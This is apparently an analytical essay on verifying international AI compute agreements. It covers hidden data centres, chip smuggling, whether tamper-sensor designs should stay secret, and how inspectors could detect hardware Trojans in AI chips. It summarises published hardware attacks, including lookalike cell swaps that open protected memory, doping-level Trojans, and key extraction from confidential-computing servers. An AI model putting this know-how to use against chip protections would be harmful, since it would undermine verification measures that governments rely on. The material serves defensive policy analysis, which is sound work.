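Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work in known data centres as a separate problem from undeclared data centres, and argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 96 percent chance of catching a false record at a declared site but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site. A government that wanted to cheat would use the hidden site, and a better gateway would not raise its 20 percent risk of being caught.

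Enough chips may already have been smuggled for many such sites. Baker and colleagues count a few thousand advanced chips as a large-scale cluster. One percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted computing power is 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough for one such cluster.

A gateway could still make hidden sites less useful. The owner of smuggled chips could not simply install them in a declared data centre, because their results would have to leave through the gateway. The owner would need a separate building with its own power and cooling, which intelligence agencies might notice. To run a model trained at a declared site, the owner would also have to get the model out past the gateway or carry it past the guards.

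Baker and colleagues suggest finding the hidden sites by tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This would work best for new chips, because many existing ones have already changed hands without reliable records. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips but doubt that it could prove that a government had no secret data centre. They think it could reduce the unaccounted computing power to roughly the level available from other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. A third of China's AI computing power may have been smuggled, so such a census would need a great deal of Chinese cooperation.

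Unlike a gateway, duplicated processors and crossed enclosures travel with the chip, so a smuggled chip could still report its location from Shanghai or refuse to run without a licence. But its owner would have time and a strong reason to open the enclosure, and no inspector would check it for damage. The maker would still have to decide whether to publish the layout of the sensors that protect the chip.

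## How much time secrecy buys against attackers

Keeping a sensor layout secret is more useful the longer the secret lasts, but less useful if outside reviewers would have found faults that the maker missed. Ross Anderson's 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* argued that, under certain assumptions, these two effects cancel out exactly.

### Anderson's model

Anderson borrowed a model that engineers use to predict how often large programs fail. These programs contain many flaws, and testers find the common ones first. Ten minutes of testing will probably reveal a flaw that appears about every ten minutes, while a flaw that appears once in a million hours will probably remain hidden through years of testing. A flaw that appears at a rate of ε per hour has a probability of e^(−εt) of surviving t hours of testing.

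In a program that has already had a lot of testing, the number of flaws with rates near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Multiplying each rate by the flaw's chance of survival, and adding up over all rates, gives the rate at which the remaining flaws turn up:

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

K depends on the code's initial quality. Reliability grows only in proportion to testing. If K is 1, a program tested for 10,000 hours will run for about 10,000 more hours before the next flaw appears.

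Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This slows attackers, but it also slows friendly testers, who then remove fewer flaws. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 5, then 10,000 hours of testing without the code find only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with it. An attacker who had the code would then find the next flaw in about 2,000 hours. An attacker without it would take five times as long, or about 10,000 hours, which is the same as if everyone had had the code from the start.

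This result holds only if the program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws are independent and alike, people find them at random, and the maker fixes each one at once. Anderson lists these conditions in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* and stresses that real products often violate them. The result is therefore useful mainly for showing where to look for differences between open and closed designs.

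### Where AI chips depart from the model

The maker's engineers test a chip using its full drawings, which gives them an advantage over outside testers. In ordinary software this advantage soon stops mattering, because tens of thousands of outside users test the program without the code and report what goes wrong. Hardly anyone outside the maker tests tamper sensors. A company that rents out GPUs may report a crash, but it has no reason to try to get past the enclosure.

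Secrecy then gives the maker a real advantage. If its engineers spend 10,000 hours testing with the drawings and λ is still 5, an attacker without the drawings needs about 50,000 hours to find a flaw. Publishing the drawings cuts this to 10,000 hours unless outsiders help. If the maker tests for t hours and friendly outsiders add s hours, publication leaves the chip safer only when

s > (λ − 1)t.

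In this example, outsiders would have to contribute more than 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. They might need less time than that. Anderson observes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than competitors, or research students who want the glory. But a volunteer can't easily practise on a chip that costs $30,000.

Repairs are a bigger problem, because the maker cannot move the sensors in chips it has already sold. Anderson cites a related suggestion by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that even in software, publishing and fixing a flaw may do net harm, because it makes patched copies only slightly safer but makes unpatched copies trivial to attack. Every chip sold with a flawed circuit stays unpatched, so a maker that wants help from outsiders should show them the design before manufacturing the chips.

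Attackers can also choose where to concentrate their effort. Anderson's extreme example is a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, but the chance that these include the one the attacker will use is only 0.1 percent. Attackers have this advantage whether the design is open or closed, and it makes a small mechanism with few possible flaws safer than a large one.

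Secrecy can also make the maker slower to fix flaws. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. A maker that expected nobody to publish would have had even less reason to hurry.

### Swire's conditions for disclosure

Law professor Peter Swire asked why cryptographers publish their systems while armies hide theirs. His 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosure makes open-source software more secure if attackers learn little they could not have found anyway and many defenders learn how to protect themselves. Disclosing a military base's defences tells attackers a lot but helps the defenders little, because their chain of command can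 already tell them what to do.

A chip's sensor layout is closer to the military base in this respect, because only the maker can change it, and the maker can instruct its engineers privately. Telling thousands of data centres about a gap in the sensors would not help them close it, and some of their owners might be the attackers.

But a military base is harder than a chip to attack repeatedly without being noticed. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves, which works well against somebody who walks down the path once but badly if people can come back, learn from each attempt and tell their friends. Owners of AI chips can do all of this in a private laboratory without alerting the maker.

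Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which permanently freeze the copy being attacked. Trying them would be foolish with a single copy, but an attacker with many copies can try each way until one works. With the same odds, an attacker facing a $30,000 chip that destroys itself when it detects tampering would ruin between zero and eleven chips, or 5.5 on average, at a cost of about $165,000. The method that worked could then be used on every chip with the same design.

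Some defenses stay secret through repeated attacks. Swire points out that a hidden camera, unlike a pit trap, does not reveal itself to the people it catches. This may be why American investigators could keep hiding trackers in chip shipments even after smugglers began looking for them.

Neither model can be used to predict how many months a design will stay secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP), gives this as a reason to prefer secret keys. Engineers can calculate how long an attacker would need to guess a random key, but nobody can predict how long an attacker will need to work out a design. Any estimate of how long a design will stay secret has to come from past cases.

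### Four public defeats

The table gives the time from each product's release to the date when researchers or developers publicly defeated it.

| Product | Released | Publicly defeated | Time | Resources |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| MIFARE Classic card | 1994 | December 2007 | 13 years | A few researchers with laboratory access |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | February 2021 | May 2022 | 14 months | Developers of mining software |
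| IBM 4758 security module | 1997 | November 2001 | 4 years | Two researchers and about $1,000 of equipment |
| Confidential computing on servers | 2021 to 2023 | October 2025 | 2 to 4 years | Academic teams, each with under $1,000 of equipment |

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used in London's Oyster system and many others. Its maker, now called NXP, kept the cipher secret. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, showed that a mostly automated approach made it affordable to recover a cipher from the chip alone. Engineers had commonly assumed this would cost too much. UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) reported several serious weaknesses in the cipher and in the way the card generated random numbers. Once the cipher was known, the quickest attacks listed by Nohl (2008) took about 30 seconds, in one case on an ordinary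 PC.

The Dutch government began to reconsider its plan to use the card for public transport across the country. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen then worked out the cipher by a different method. NXP asked a court to block publication, arguing that the article would help people break into buildings and travel without paying, according to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. The judge refused on 18 July 2008, citing freedom of expression, and Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) said the article would appear at a conference in October. London stopped issuing Oyster cards with the old chip in early 2010.

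In this case secrecy hid flaws that reviewers would probably have caught before transport companies bought the cards. Some flaws might have remained, because, as Nohl noted, such a small, cheap chip has little room for good cryptography, but buyers would at least have known about them. The thirteen years may also reflect a lack of interest more than the difficulty of the work, since the cipher fell quickly once a few capable people wanted to break it. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review hurts later. Outsiders also found weaknesses in the secret designs of TETRA, a radio standard for emergency services, and Clipper, a US government encryption chip.

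Nvidia's limiter is the closest precedent for a chip security mechanism, because it restricted what owners could do with their own GPUs. In 2021 gamers could not find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so Nvidia made new cards detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Nvidia did not publish how the cards recognised mining. It said the chip and its software checked each other to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

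Within three weeks Nvidia itself released a test version of its driver that lifted the limit on some cards by mistake. Later cards had a stronger limiter, but by August 2021 developers had recovered about 70 percent of full speed. In February 2022 hackers stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter. In May the mining company NiceHash offered software that miners could download to restore full speed. It is not clear whether the stolen files helped anyone defeat the limiter.

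Secrecy probably delayed this break. The limiter had to recognise mining from how the chip was working, so anyone who knew the exact rule could have started trying to disguise the work on the first day. The delay was useful because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, only four months after the limiter was fully defeated. A mechanism for recognising forbidden AI training would depend on a similar rule, whereas a location check relies on a key and a clock.

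The IBM 4758 was a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs, and the first device to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140. In 2001, two Cambridge researchers, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from one. They needed about 20 minutes with the module, two days of computing and the permissions of one bank employee. The weakness was in software whose manual IBM had published, and IBM fixed the weakness within a few months. The attack did not involve opening the module's enclosure, so the secrecy of the enclosure's design made no difference. No one is publicly known to have defeated the enclosure.

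Publishing the manual had not protected the module either, because hardly anybody outside the industry had studied it. A design can be public for years without getting the review that supporters of openness expect. Anderson describes the same pattern in bank PIN processors generally. The processors had existed for some 20 years and some of their manuals were online, but few outsiders paid attention until the first attacks appeared in late 2000. Researchers then found many more attacks, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective.

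The 2025 attacks matter most for attestation. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep a program private and to prove what it is doing, even on a machine that belongs to someone else. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that forging these proofs, called attestations, is practically impossible under standard assumptions. But an attacker who has the signing key can use it to sign false attestations that pass verification.

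In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the server versions of this technology, using equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. The last, TEE.fail, obtained keys from current Intel servers and signed false attestations that passed as genuine. It also showed that an owner could make work on Nvidia GPUs appear protected when it was not, although it did not extract a key from the GPU itself. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to resist people with physical access to the machine.

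Secrecy made no difference here, because the researchers needed no confidential drawings. The makers had openly accepted weaker physical protection in exchange for speed and lower cost, so the flaw was more a deliberate choice than something reviewers had missed. Fully correcting it would require new hardware. This matters for AI chips because a smuggler or a host has the physical access that the makers had left out of scope.

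### How much of a chip's life a delay covers

Fourteen months is a small part of a transport card's life but could be a large part of an AI chip's. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI chip may last around three years and that a new generation arrives about every two years. If the maker corrects the known weaknesses in each new generation, attackers have to start again.

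Suppose a generation of chips sells evenly over two years and each chip stays in use for three. If someone defeats the mechanism 14 months after release, only 11 percent of the chips' total use will have occurred, because most of them will be unsold or only recently put into use. If secrecy delays the defeat by six months, the share rises to 23 percent. A mechanism that lasts four years, as the IBM module did, protects 92 percent of the total use.

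Six months of secrecy can therefore be valuable, but most of the chips' use takes place after attackers defeat the mechanism. Making the mechanism strong enough to last four years protects far more of that use. The calculation depends on two uncertain assumptions, that every chip becomes vulnerable at once and that buyers lose interest after three years.

### Cases that nobody published

This sample of four products makes secrecy look worse than it is, because it includes only designs that someone broke and publicly reported breaking. It leaves out secret designs that were never broken, and there may be many of them, since a company has little reason to announce that nobody has broken its product.

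Other missing cases make secrecy look more effective than it is. Criminals who can open a module will keep quiet so that they can go on using the method, and intelligence agencies have even more reason to do so. Anderson notes that the US government preferred makers of some products to report flaws to the authorities first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. The times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long secrecy held attackers off. For example, someone may have broken the MIFARE Classic long before December 2007 and used the break to travel free on the London Underground.

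The record also lacks a fair comparison, because none of the four products had an otherwise identical version with a published design. The judgments above about what secrecy contributed to each case are therefore informed guesses. Anderson suggested studying programs that had split into open and closed versions, which would come closer to an experiment, but that isn't possible with these four products.

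*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reaches a conclusion that fits this mixed evidence. It accepts that hiding a well-protected system can make it harder to attack, but argues that relying on secrecy as the main protection is risky and gives makers a false sense of security. On that view, the MIFARE Classic failed because the cipher behind the secrecy was weak.

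### Cheaper reverse engineering with AI

The older cases may overstate how long a secret would last now. To understand unpublished firmware, specialists have to turn machine code back into something people can read, which used to take months of skilled work. AI models can now do much of this work. Chris Lewis, a programmer rebuilding the source code of a 1999 Nintendo 64 game, reported in early 2026 that the share of the code he had matched exactly to the original had risen from about a quarter to well over half since he began using Anthropic's Claude.

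A test by the software company Quesma, also in early 2026, is closer to what a foreign inspector would want. Its engineers hid backdoors in finished programs and asked AI models to find them without the source code. The best model found about half, and many models raised false alarms about clean programs. Newer models are considerably stronger.

In Anderson's terms, these tools reduce λ for firmware. If λ fell from 5 to 1.5, the attacker in the earlier example would need 15,000 hours instead of 50,000, and AI would reduce that number further. The maker can use the same tools to find flaws before release, and has the source code to work from. A host that suspects a backdoor can also use them to search unpublished firmware without asking permission. It would first need a readable copy, though, and the maker can encrypt the firmware so that only the chip can decrypt it.

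Much less of this applies to circuits and sensors. AI can help interpret pictures of a chip, which Nohl and colleagues had already largely automated in 2008, but attackers still have to obtain the chips, prepare them and pay for any they ruin. They also have to test a sensor's reaction to an attack on a real chip. There appears to be no public demonstration of AI defeating a tamper-resistant enclosure.

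Physical attacks are getting cheaper for other reasons. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and other tools used to examine and alter chips are falling in price, and that machine learning has improved methods of extracting secrets from a chip's behaviour. But circuits are also getting smaller and gaining more layers, which makes it harder for attackers to find the part they need and, O'Gara and colleagues add, for defenders to find malicious changes.

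### Smugglers, owners and states

Judging by the mining limiter, secrecy could hold back smugglers for about a year, and probably less if the protection is mostly in firmware. Most miners couldn't defeat the limiter themselves, but a few developers did it for everyone. Before that, miners could still recover part of the lost speed. A partial bypass may not help a smuggler, because a chip that still reports its location would reveal that it is in Shanghai.

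Against owners with physical access, a strong barrier has mattered more than a secret design. In 2025, academic teams needed less than $1,000 to defeat server protections that were not built to resist physical attack. The IBM module's enclosure was built to resist it, and nobody is publicly known to have opened one to get at the keys. Its design was also mostly secret, but no one can tell how much the secrecy contributed. A maker with a limited budget would do better to start with the enclosure, because hiding the design of a weak one would not have stopped the 2025 attacks.

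There is almost no public evidence about attacks by states, and none of the four defeats came from a government laboratory. But the cases do limit how much a state would need, because a national laboratory could have done what a few researchers did with borrowed equipment, sooner and on many more samples. It could also have stolen the drawings, as hackers with far fewer resources stole Nvidia's files in 2022. An American official planning an agreement with China would have to assume that a sensor layout might stay secret for only months, and that nobody would announce when the secrecy had failed.

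## Whether a state can check that a chip matches its published design

Suppose the US publishes the full design of its location check, and Chinese engineers study it for a year without finding a backdoor. Ten thousand chips then arrive at a data centre in Shanghai. The engineers trust the design but do not know whether the factory followed it. Somebody could have added a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip during its design or manufacture, and the published files would not show it. Britain's Huawei centre tried to check software by recompiling its source code, but the engineers cannot do that with a chip, so they have to examine the silicon.

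### From source description to finished chip

Engineers first write a text description, called the source, of what the chip stores and computes. Design software converts the source into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. More software turns the netlist into a layout, which gives the shape and position of everything on each layer of the chip. The factory makes masks from the layout and uses them as stencils to print the layers onto silicon. It then cuts the silicon into dies, which other companies may test and package. According to *Trustless Supply Chains*, an article from the blockchain research company Flashbots, as many as ten parties can have access to a chip during these last steps.

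The chip's designer may not draw the layout. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes owners who give a netlist to an outside design house, which produces the layout for the factory. Someone with access at any step could change the chip.

| Step | What someone could change |
|---|---|
| Source description | Add a hidden function, or include a licensed block that contains one |
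| Netlist and layout | Add or swap logic gates |
| Mask | Alter the printed pattern, and so every chip made from it |
| Die | Alter the chemistry of the silicon without changing any visible shape |
| Secret key | Keep a copy |
| Package | Substitute a different die |

The published source description may be incomplete, and a reader cannot inspect the parts it omits. Chip makers license blocks of circuitry from other companies, often under contracts that forbid publication. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says there is little transparency about how secure such blocks are.

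A copied key is a problem even in a perfectly built chip. If a company generates the key elsewhere and writes it into the chip, it can keep a copy, and inspecting the silicon would not reveal the copy. Flashbots therefore wants each chip to generate its own key, preferably after the chip has passed through most of the supply chain.

### What microscope images have shown

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of whether inspectors can find a Trojan. The researchers used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations with finer features. One researcher had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the group had both the chips and their layouts.

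The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one team made ten changes to each chip's layout file instead. In four places, the file now showed inactive filler where the chip had a working cell (a small standard building block that performs a logical operation), as if a factory had added the cell. In the other six, it showed a different cell from the one on the chip, as if a factory had swapped them. A second team, which did not know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software then compared the images with the layout, cell by cell. The table gives Puschner and colleagues' results.

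| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check each one by eye. Dirt caused some of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

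All three misses were swapped cells on the 28 nm chip, where the software found seven of the ten changes but only three of the six swaps. With so few changes, the result is compatible with a true detection rate for that generation of anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent.

It was also unclear whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images with a better comparison method, which found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. However, the 2023 team had swapped cells more or less at random, whereas a real attacker would choose cells that look alike.

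Dorschel and colleagues found such lookalikes in all four generations. At 28 nm, their method could not distinguish five pairs of cells with different functions, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nm and none at 65 nm. Sharper images would not solve this, because the features the method compares are the same in both cells of each pair.

They then tested what an attacker could do with lookalikes on Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. In a simulated 28 nm version, swapping two cells gave every program full access to protected memory, where a chip may keep its keys. They did not manufacture the altered chip. A Trojan this crude might be noticed when the chip is used, but one that stayed dormant until triggered would need more changes.

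Designers can largely prevent this by not using the lookalike cells. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28 nm design worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05 percent each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The designer has to exclude the cells before manufacture, so this does not help with chips already in use.

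AI chips such as the H100 are several generations newer than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as cells shrink, though their data include only one 28 nm chip. Nobody appears to have published a comparable imaging test on a newer generation. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest at 7 nm, but the contest used layouts, not manufactured chips. Four teams totalling 23 designers tried to make layouts resistant to Trojans, and three attackers tried to insert Trojans into them. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

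The size of AI chips is another obstacle. Imaging just under 1 square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. An H100 die measures about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope working at that rate would need about three and a half years to image it, and finer features would probably slow it down. A separate guarantee processor of 5 square millimetres would take about eight days at the same rate.

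These images also show only the lowest layer, which contains the cells, so they would not reveal a change to the wiring above. Baker and colleagues quote a figure from the equipment maker ASML that modern chips have up to 100 layers. To check the wiring, a laboratory has to remove and photograph one layer after another.

### Why the inspector needs the layout

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was available and contained no backdoor. A state checking a rival's chip can't assume either of these things. If the maker keeps the design secret, the state has nothing to compare its images with. If the maker publishes only the source description, the state cannot tell where each cell should be.

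Publishing a chip's layout is harder than publishing its source description. Designers build the layout from a kit of cells that belongs to the factory, and the factory's confidentiality agreements usually cover both the kit and the layout, so projects such as OpenTitan can publish their logic but not their chips' layouts. Flashbots reports that the most advanced factory process with a public kit is 130 nm. Making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much, and the chip may be five to ten times worse in speed or power use.

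A layout would also show any tamper sensors on the die. The maker could keep these sensors secret by leaving those areas out of the published file, but a rival's inspectors would then be unable to check them for Trojans. This problem does not apply to sensors in the enclosure, which do not appear in the chip's layout.

Without the layout, inspectors could compare chips with one another, which would expose a chip that differed from the rest but not a Trojan that every chip shared. They could also try to work out the logic from images of all the layers. Xu, Franck and Pagliarini (2026), in *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques*, trace such methods from manual study to machine learning. But matching the result to the source description is still unsolved.

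Flashbots suggests controlled disclosure, in which the factory shows the layout to several reviewers. They would check that the layout follows from the public netlist and that images of a real chip match the layout. Other inspectors could then use those images as a reference. One honest reviewer would be enough to expose a false match, but the factory would choose the reviewers and might object to anyone publishing images of its chips.

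### Trojans without a visible shape

Even with a complete layout and perfect images of every shape, a state could miss some Trojans. Factories add traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, a process called doping. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that altering the doping, without changing any shapes on the chip, could make the chip's secret keys easy to guess while it still passed its standard tests.

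Special microscope techniques can make doping visible, and Flashbots notes that destructive inspection has detected even Trojans made by altering the doping. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of this kind across a whole die would be costly and difficult. Inspectors might use these techniques only on the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number generator, but an attacker who knew this could alter the doping elsewhere.

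### Inspecting a sample

Methods that take a chip apart also destroy it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If they pick each chip with probability p, the formula for the gateway's records also gives their chance of picking at least one of n altered chips:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing. At $30,000 per chip, this would add about $30 to the cost of each chip, plus the laboratory's fees.

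| Chips with a Trojan (n) | Chance of picking at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The chance of finding the Trojan is lower than the chance of sampling an altered chip. Aarne and Petrie would allow laboratories to image only some of the sampled chips. If they imaged one in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63 percent to 9.5 percent. If they imaged every sampled chip but recognised only half of the Trojans, as with the swapped cells at 28 nm, the chance of finding one would be 39 percent for 1,000 altered chips and 78 percent for 3,000. If the Trojan used lookalike cells or altered doping that the images could not show, a larger sample would not help.

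How much protection sampling gives depends on how many altered chips an attacker needs. Altering a mask puts the Trojan in every chip printed from it, so a good image of one chip could expose the Trojan. Hiding a large training run would take thousands of altered chips. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that stealing a model might take only one, and sampling would almost never catch it. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so dozens of clean samples cannot guarantee that the next chip is clean.

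Random assignment makes sampling more effective. Aarne and Petrie propose allocating chips to customers as randomly as possible, so that an attacker couldn't buy up an altered batch. Suppose Chinese data centres receive a third of all chips and China needs 1,000 altered ones to hide a training run. It would have to alter about 3,000, and the chance that inspectors pick at least one would rise from 63 to 95 percent.

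The method works less well against espionage. If an American agency wanted to get one altered chip into a Chinese data centre that received 1 percent of production, it would have to alter about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of success. Inspectors would have only a 26 percent chance of picking one of them.

A host could also replace a chip after inspection. Inspectors could record each chip's public key and check it again later. Harack and colleagues also suggest sending signed challenges every few seconds so that the host has little time to alter the hardware. Both measures fail if the host has copied the chip's private key.

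### Watching the factory

Inspectors might instead watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body with cameras and staff from each major bloc in every facility that makes guarantee processors. Where feasible, its representatives would have to authorise any change of design on the factory's machines. A separate organisation would test every processor at randomly chosen sites, with the processors shipped there in tamper-evident packaging. Intelligence agencies could earn rewards for finding ways to cheat.

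An attacker would have to alter the equipment unnoticed, steer the altered chips to a compromised test site and then get them past the final sampling. Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version of this scheme would make production a less attractive target than other parts of the system. That is plausible for a saboteur who has to deceive everyone, but nobody has tested such a scheme. Production in a trusted country would still need supervision because, as *Chip Backdoors* points out, spies can recruit staff there too.

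The main obstacle to supervision is secrecy. Harack and colleagues warn that supervision could reveal the trade secrets of leading factories such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia, and that the companies' governments would resist it. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so Chinese inspectors there would be especially hard to accept. An older factory that made only guarantee processors would have fewer secrets to protect.

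### Programmable chips and infrared light

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the buyer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. If the factory doesn't know where on the chip the key will be, it has trouble planting a Trojan to steal it. The hardware designer Andrew Huang used an FPGA in Precursor, a pocket device for storing secrets, partly for this reason. Two states could each generate the file from public source code, compare the results and arrange the logic differently on each chip.

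However, the FPGA's own circuits are usually secret, and a Trojan could target the part that loads the file, which is in the same place on every chip. The enclosure would also have to stop the owner from loading a different file. FPGAs are also slower and larger than fixed chips with the same function, which is a drawback for a guarantee processor that must handle all of an AI chip's traffic.

Huang has also developed a way to inspect chips without destroying them. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera can photograph some of a chip's structure from the back. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, but they can reveal large changes in how densely the chip is packed. Flashbots estimates that a Trojan that waits for a particular 64-bit signal needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough to notice, but a swap of two cells would be too small.

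Infrared inspection requires a clear view of the back of the chip, which rules out many tamper-resistant coverings. If the maker adds the covering after inspection, later inspectors can check the covering but not the chip. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also put power wiring on the back, where its metal would block the light. Infrared inspection is therefore better suited to a small guarantee processor made with an older process than to the AI chip beside it.

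### Combining partial checks

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed countermeasures from design through manufacture and found that no single technique protects a chip sufficiently. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey in support of their gateway, say its conclusion applies to highly capable adversaries. Such an adversary might use a malicious licensed block, alter the doping or substitute the die, and no update could repair the chip afterwards.

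Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do the most damage. Neutral authorities could carry out the checks, using methods that protect companies' data. The US is also developing graded standards for its own custom chips. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the National Security Agency published a catalogue of threats and the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance in August 2026.

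Under a treaty, the guarantee processor would get the strictest checks. Two states could make it in a supervised 28 nm factory, publish its layout, exclude lookalike cells and image a sample of the finished chips. No one has done all of this for a single chip, but each measure would make a different kind of Trojan harder to hide. Harack and colleagues expect chips simple enough to inspect to perform worse than the most advanced ones, so such a processor might be too slow to handle an AI chip's traffic. A processor that only answers location checks could be much slower, but the enclosure would have to stop the owner from separating it from the AI chip and leaving it in Malaysia while the AI chip goes elsewhere.

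## Whether secrecy now rules out openness later

Inspectors cannot compare a chip with its layout until the maker lets them see the layout. The US could try to keep the design secret while smuggling is its main concern, then publish it if a treaty with China ever requires it. Four obstacles could block the later release, and some would last much longer than others.

### Four obstacles to a later release

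Publishing a hidden sensor layout weakens every chip that already uses it. In the earlier scoring example, those chips would fall from 29 points to 24 on the day of publication. The harm shrinks as the chips age, because they have less use left. On the earlier assumptions of two years of even sales and three years of use per chip, a third of the chips' total use remains three years after the first sale, 8 percent after four years, and none after five.

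Keeping a layout secret at first and publishing it later works only if the next generation of chips has a different layout. If a maker released a new generation every two years with the same layout, it would always have recent chips to protect, and there would never be a good time to publish.

Fixed circuits are another obstacle, because outsiders who read a newly published design may well find flaws that no update can correct. Chips already sold would have those flaws permanently, and the mechanism as a whole would remain flawed until a corrected generation replaced them.

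Suppliers' licences and the factory's confidentiality agreements may also prohibit the maker from publishing. A maker can pay for permission or replace a supplier's block in the next generation. If the supplier refuses, that block stays closed in the chips that already contain it.

American export rules generally do not cover unclassified information that anyone can obtain, so a company may need no licence to publish a design. But showing the unpublished drawings to a few Chinese engineers would count as an export of chip technology and would probably need a licence. A government that wanted a treaty could grant it. If the government had classified the sensors in the meantime, it would also have to declassify them, which it could do.

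Finally, China might distrust a design because the US had once hidden it. The maker would have had years to prepare an innocent explanation for a deliberate flaw. In the earlier calculation, a clean inspection lowered a foreign official's estimate of the chance of a backdoor from 20 percent to 7 percent. If years of secrecy had raised the starting estimate to 50 percent, the same inspection would lower it only to 23 percent. A second clean inspection would lower it to about 8 percent, provided the two teams' mistakes were independent. The figures are invented, but they suggest that more review can often offset past secrecy. No number of clean inspections would persuade an official who was certain of a backdoor.

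| Obstacle | Chips already sold | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Publication weakens the chips | Lasts until the chips retire | Avoidable if the maker changes the hidden layout |
| Nobody can patch fixed circuits | Permanent | Costs one design cycle |
| Licences and export rules | Lasts until the supplier or government agrees | Costs new contracts or replacement parts |
| The rival distrusts a once-hidden design | Uncertain, but more review may help | More review, or a joint design |

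The fixed circuits are the only inherently permanent obstacle, and they affect only existing chips. How much this matters depends on how quickly new chips replace them.

### How long replacement would take

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years combines 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of frontier use. A chipmaker that started in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. If it waited until a treaty in January 2030, it would finish between late 2033 and late 2037.

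The 1-to-4-year range is a rough guess. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put a major architecture change at three years from design to rollout. They count from when the manufacturer begins active work, so years of argument beforehand would be extra.

The replacement time comes from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips and depends on computing power continuing to grow quickly. A simple model shows how sensitive it is. Suppose every existing chip stays in use while total computing power multiplies by g each year. After t years the existing chips' share of the total is

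g⁻ᵗ.

If old chips stop mattering at 5 percent of the total, an invented threshold, they reach it in 3.3 years when g is 2.5 but 7.4 years when g is 1.5. A slowdown in chip sales would keep old designs relevant for much longer. Old chips could also still run existing models, so a treaty that limited more than frontier training would have to cover them for longer.

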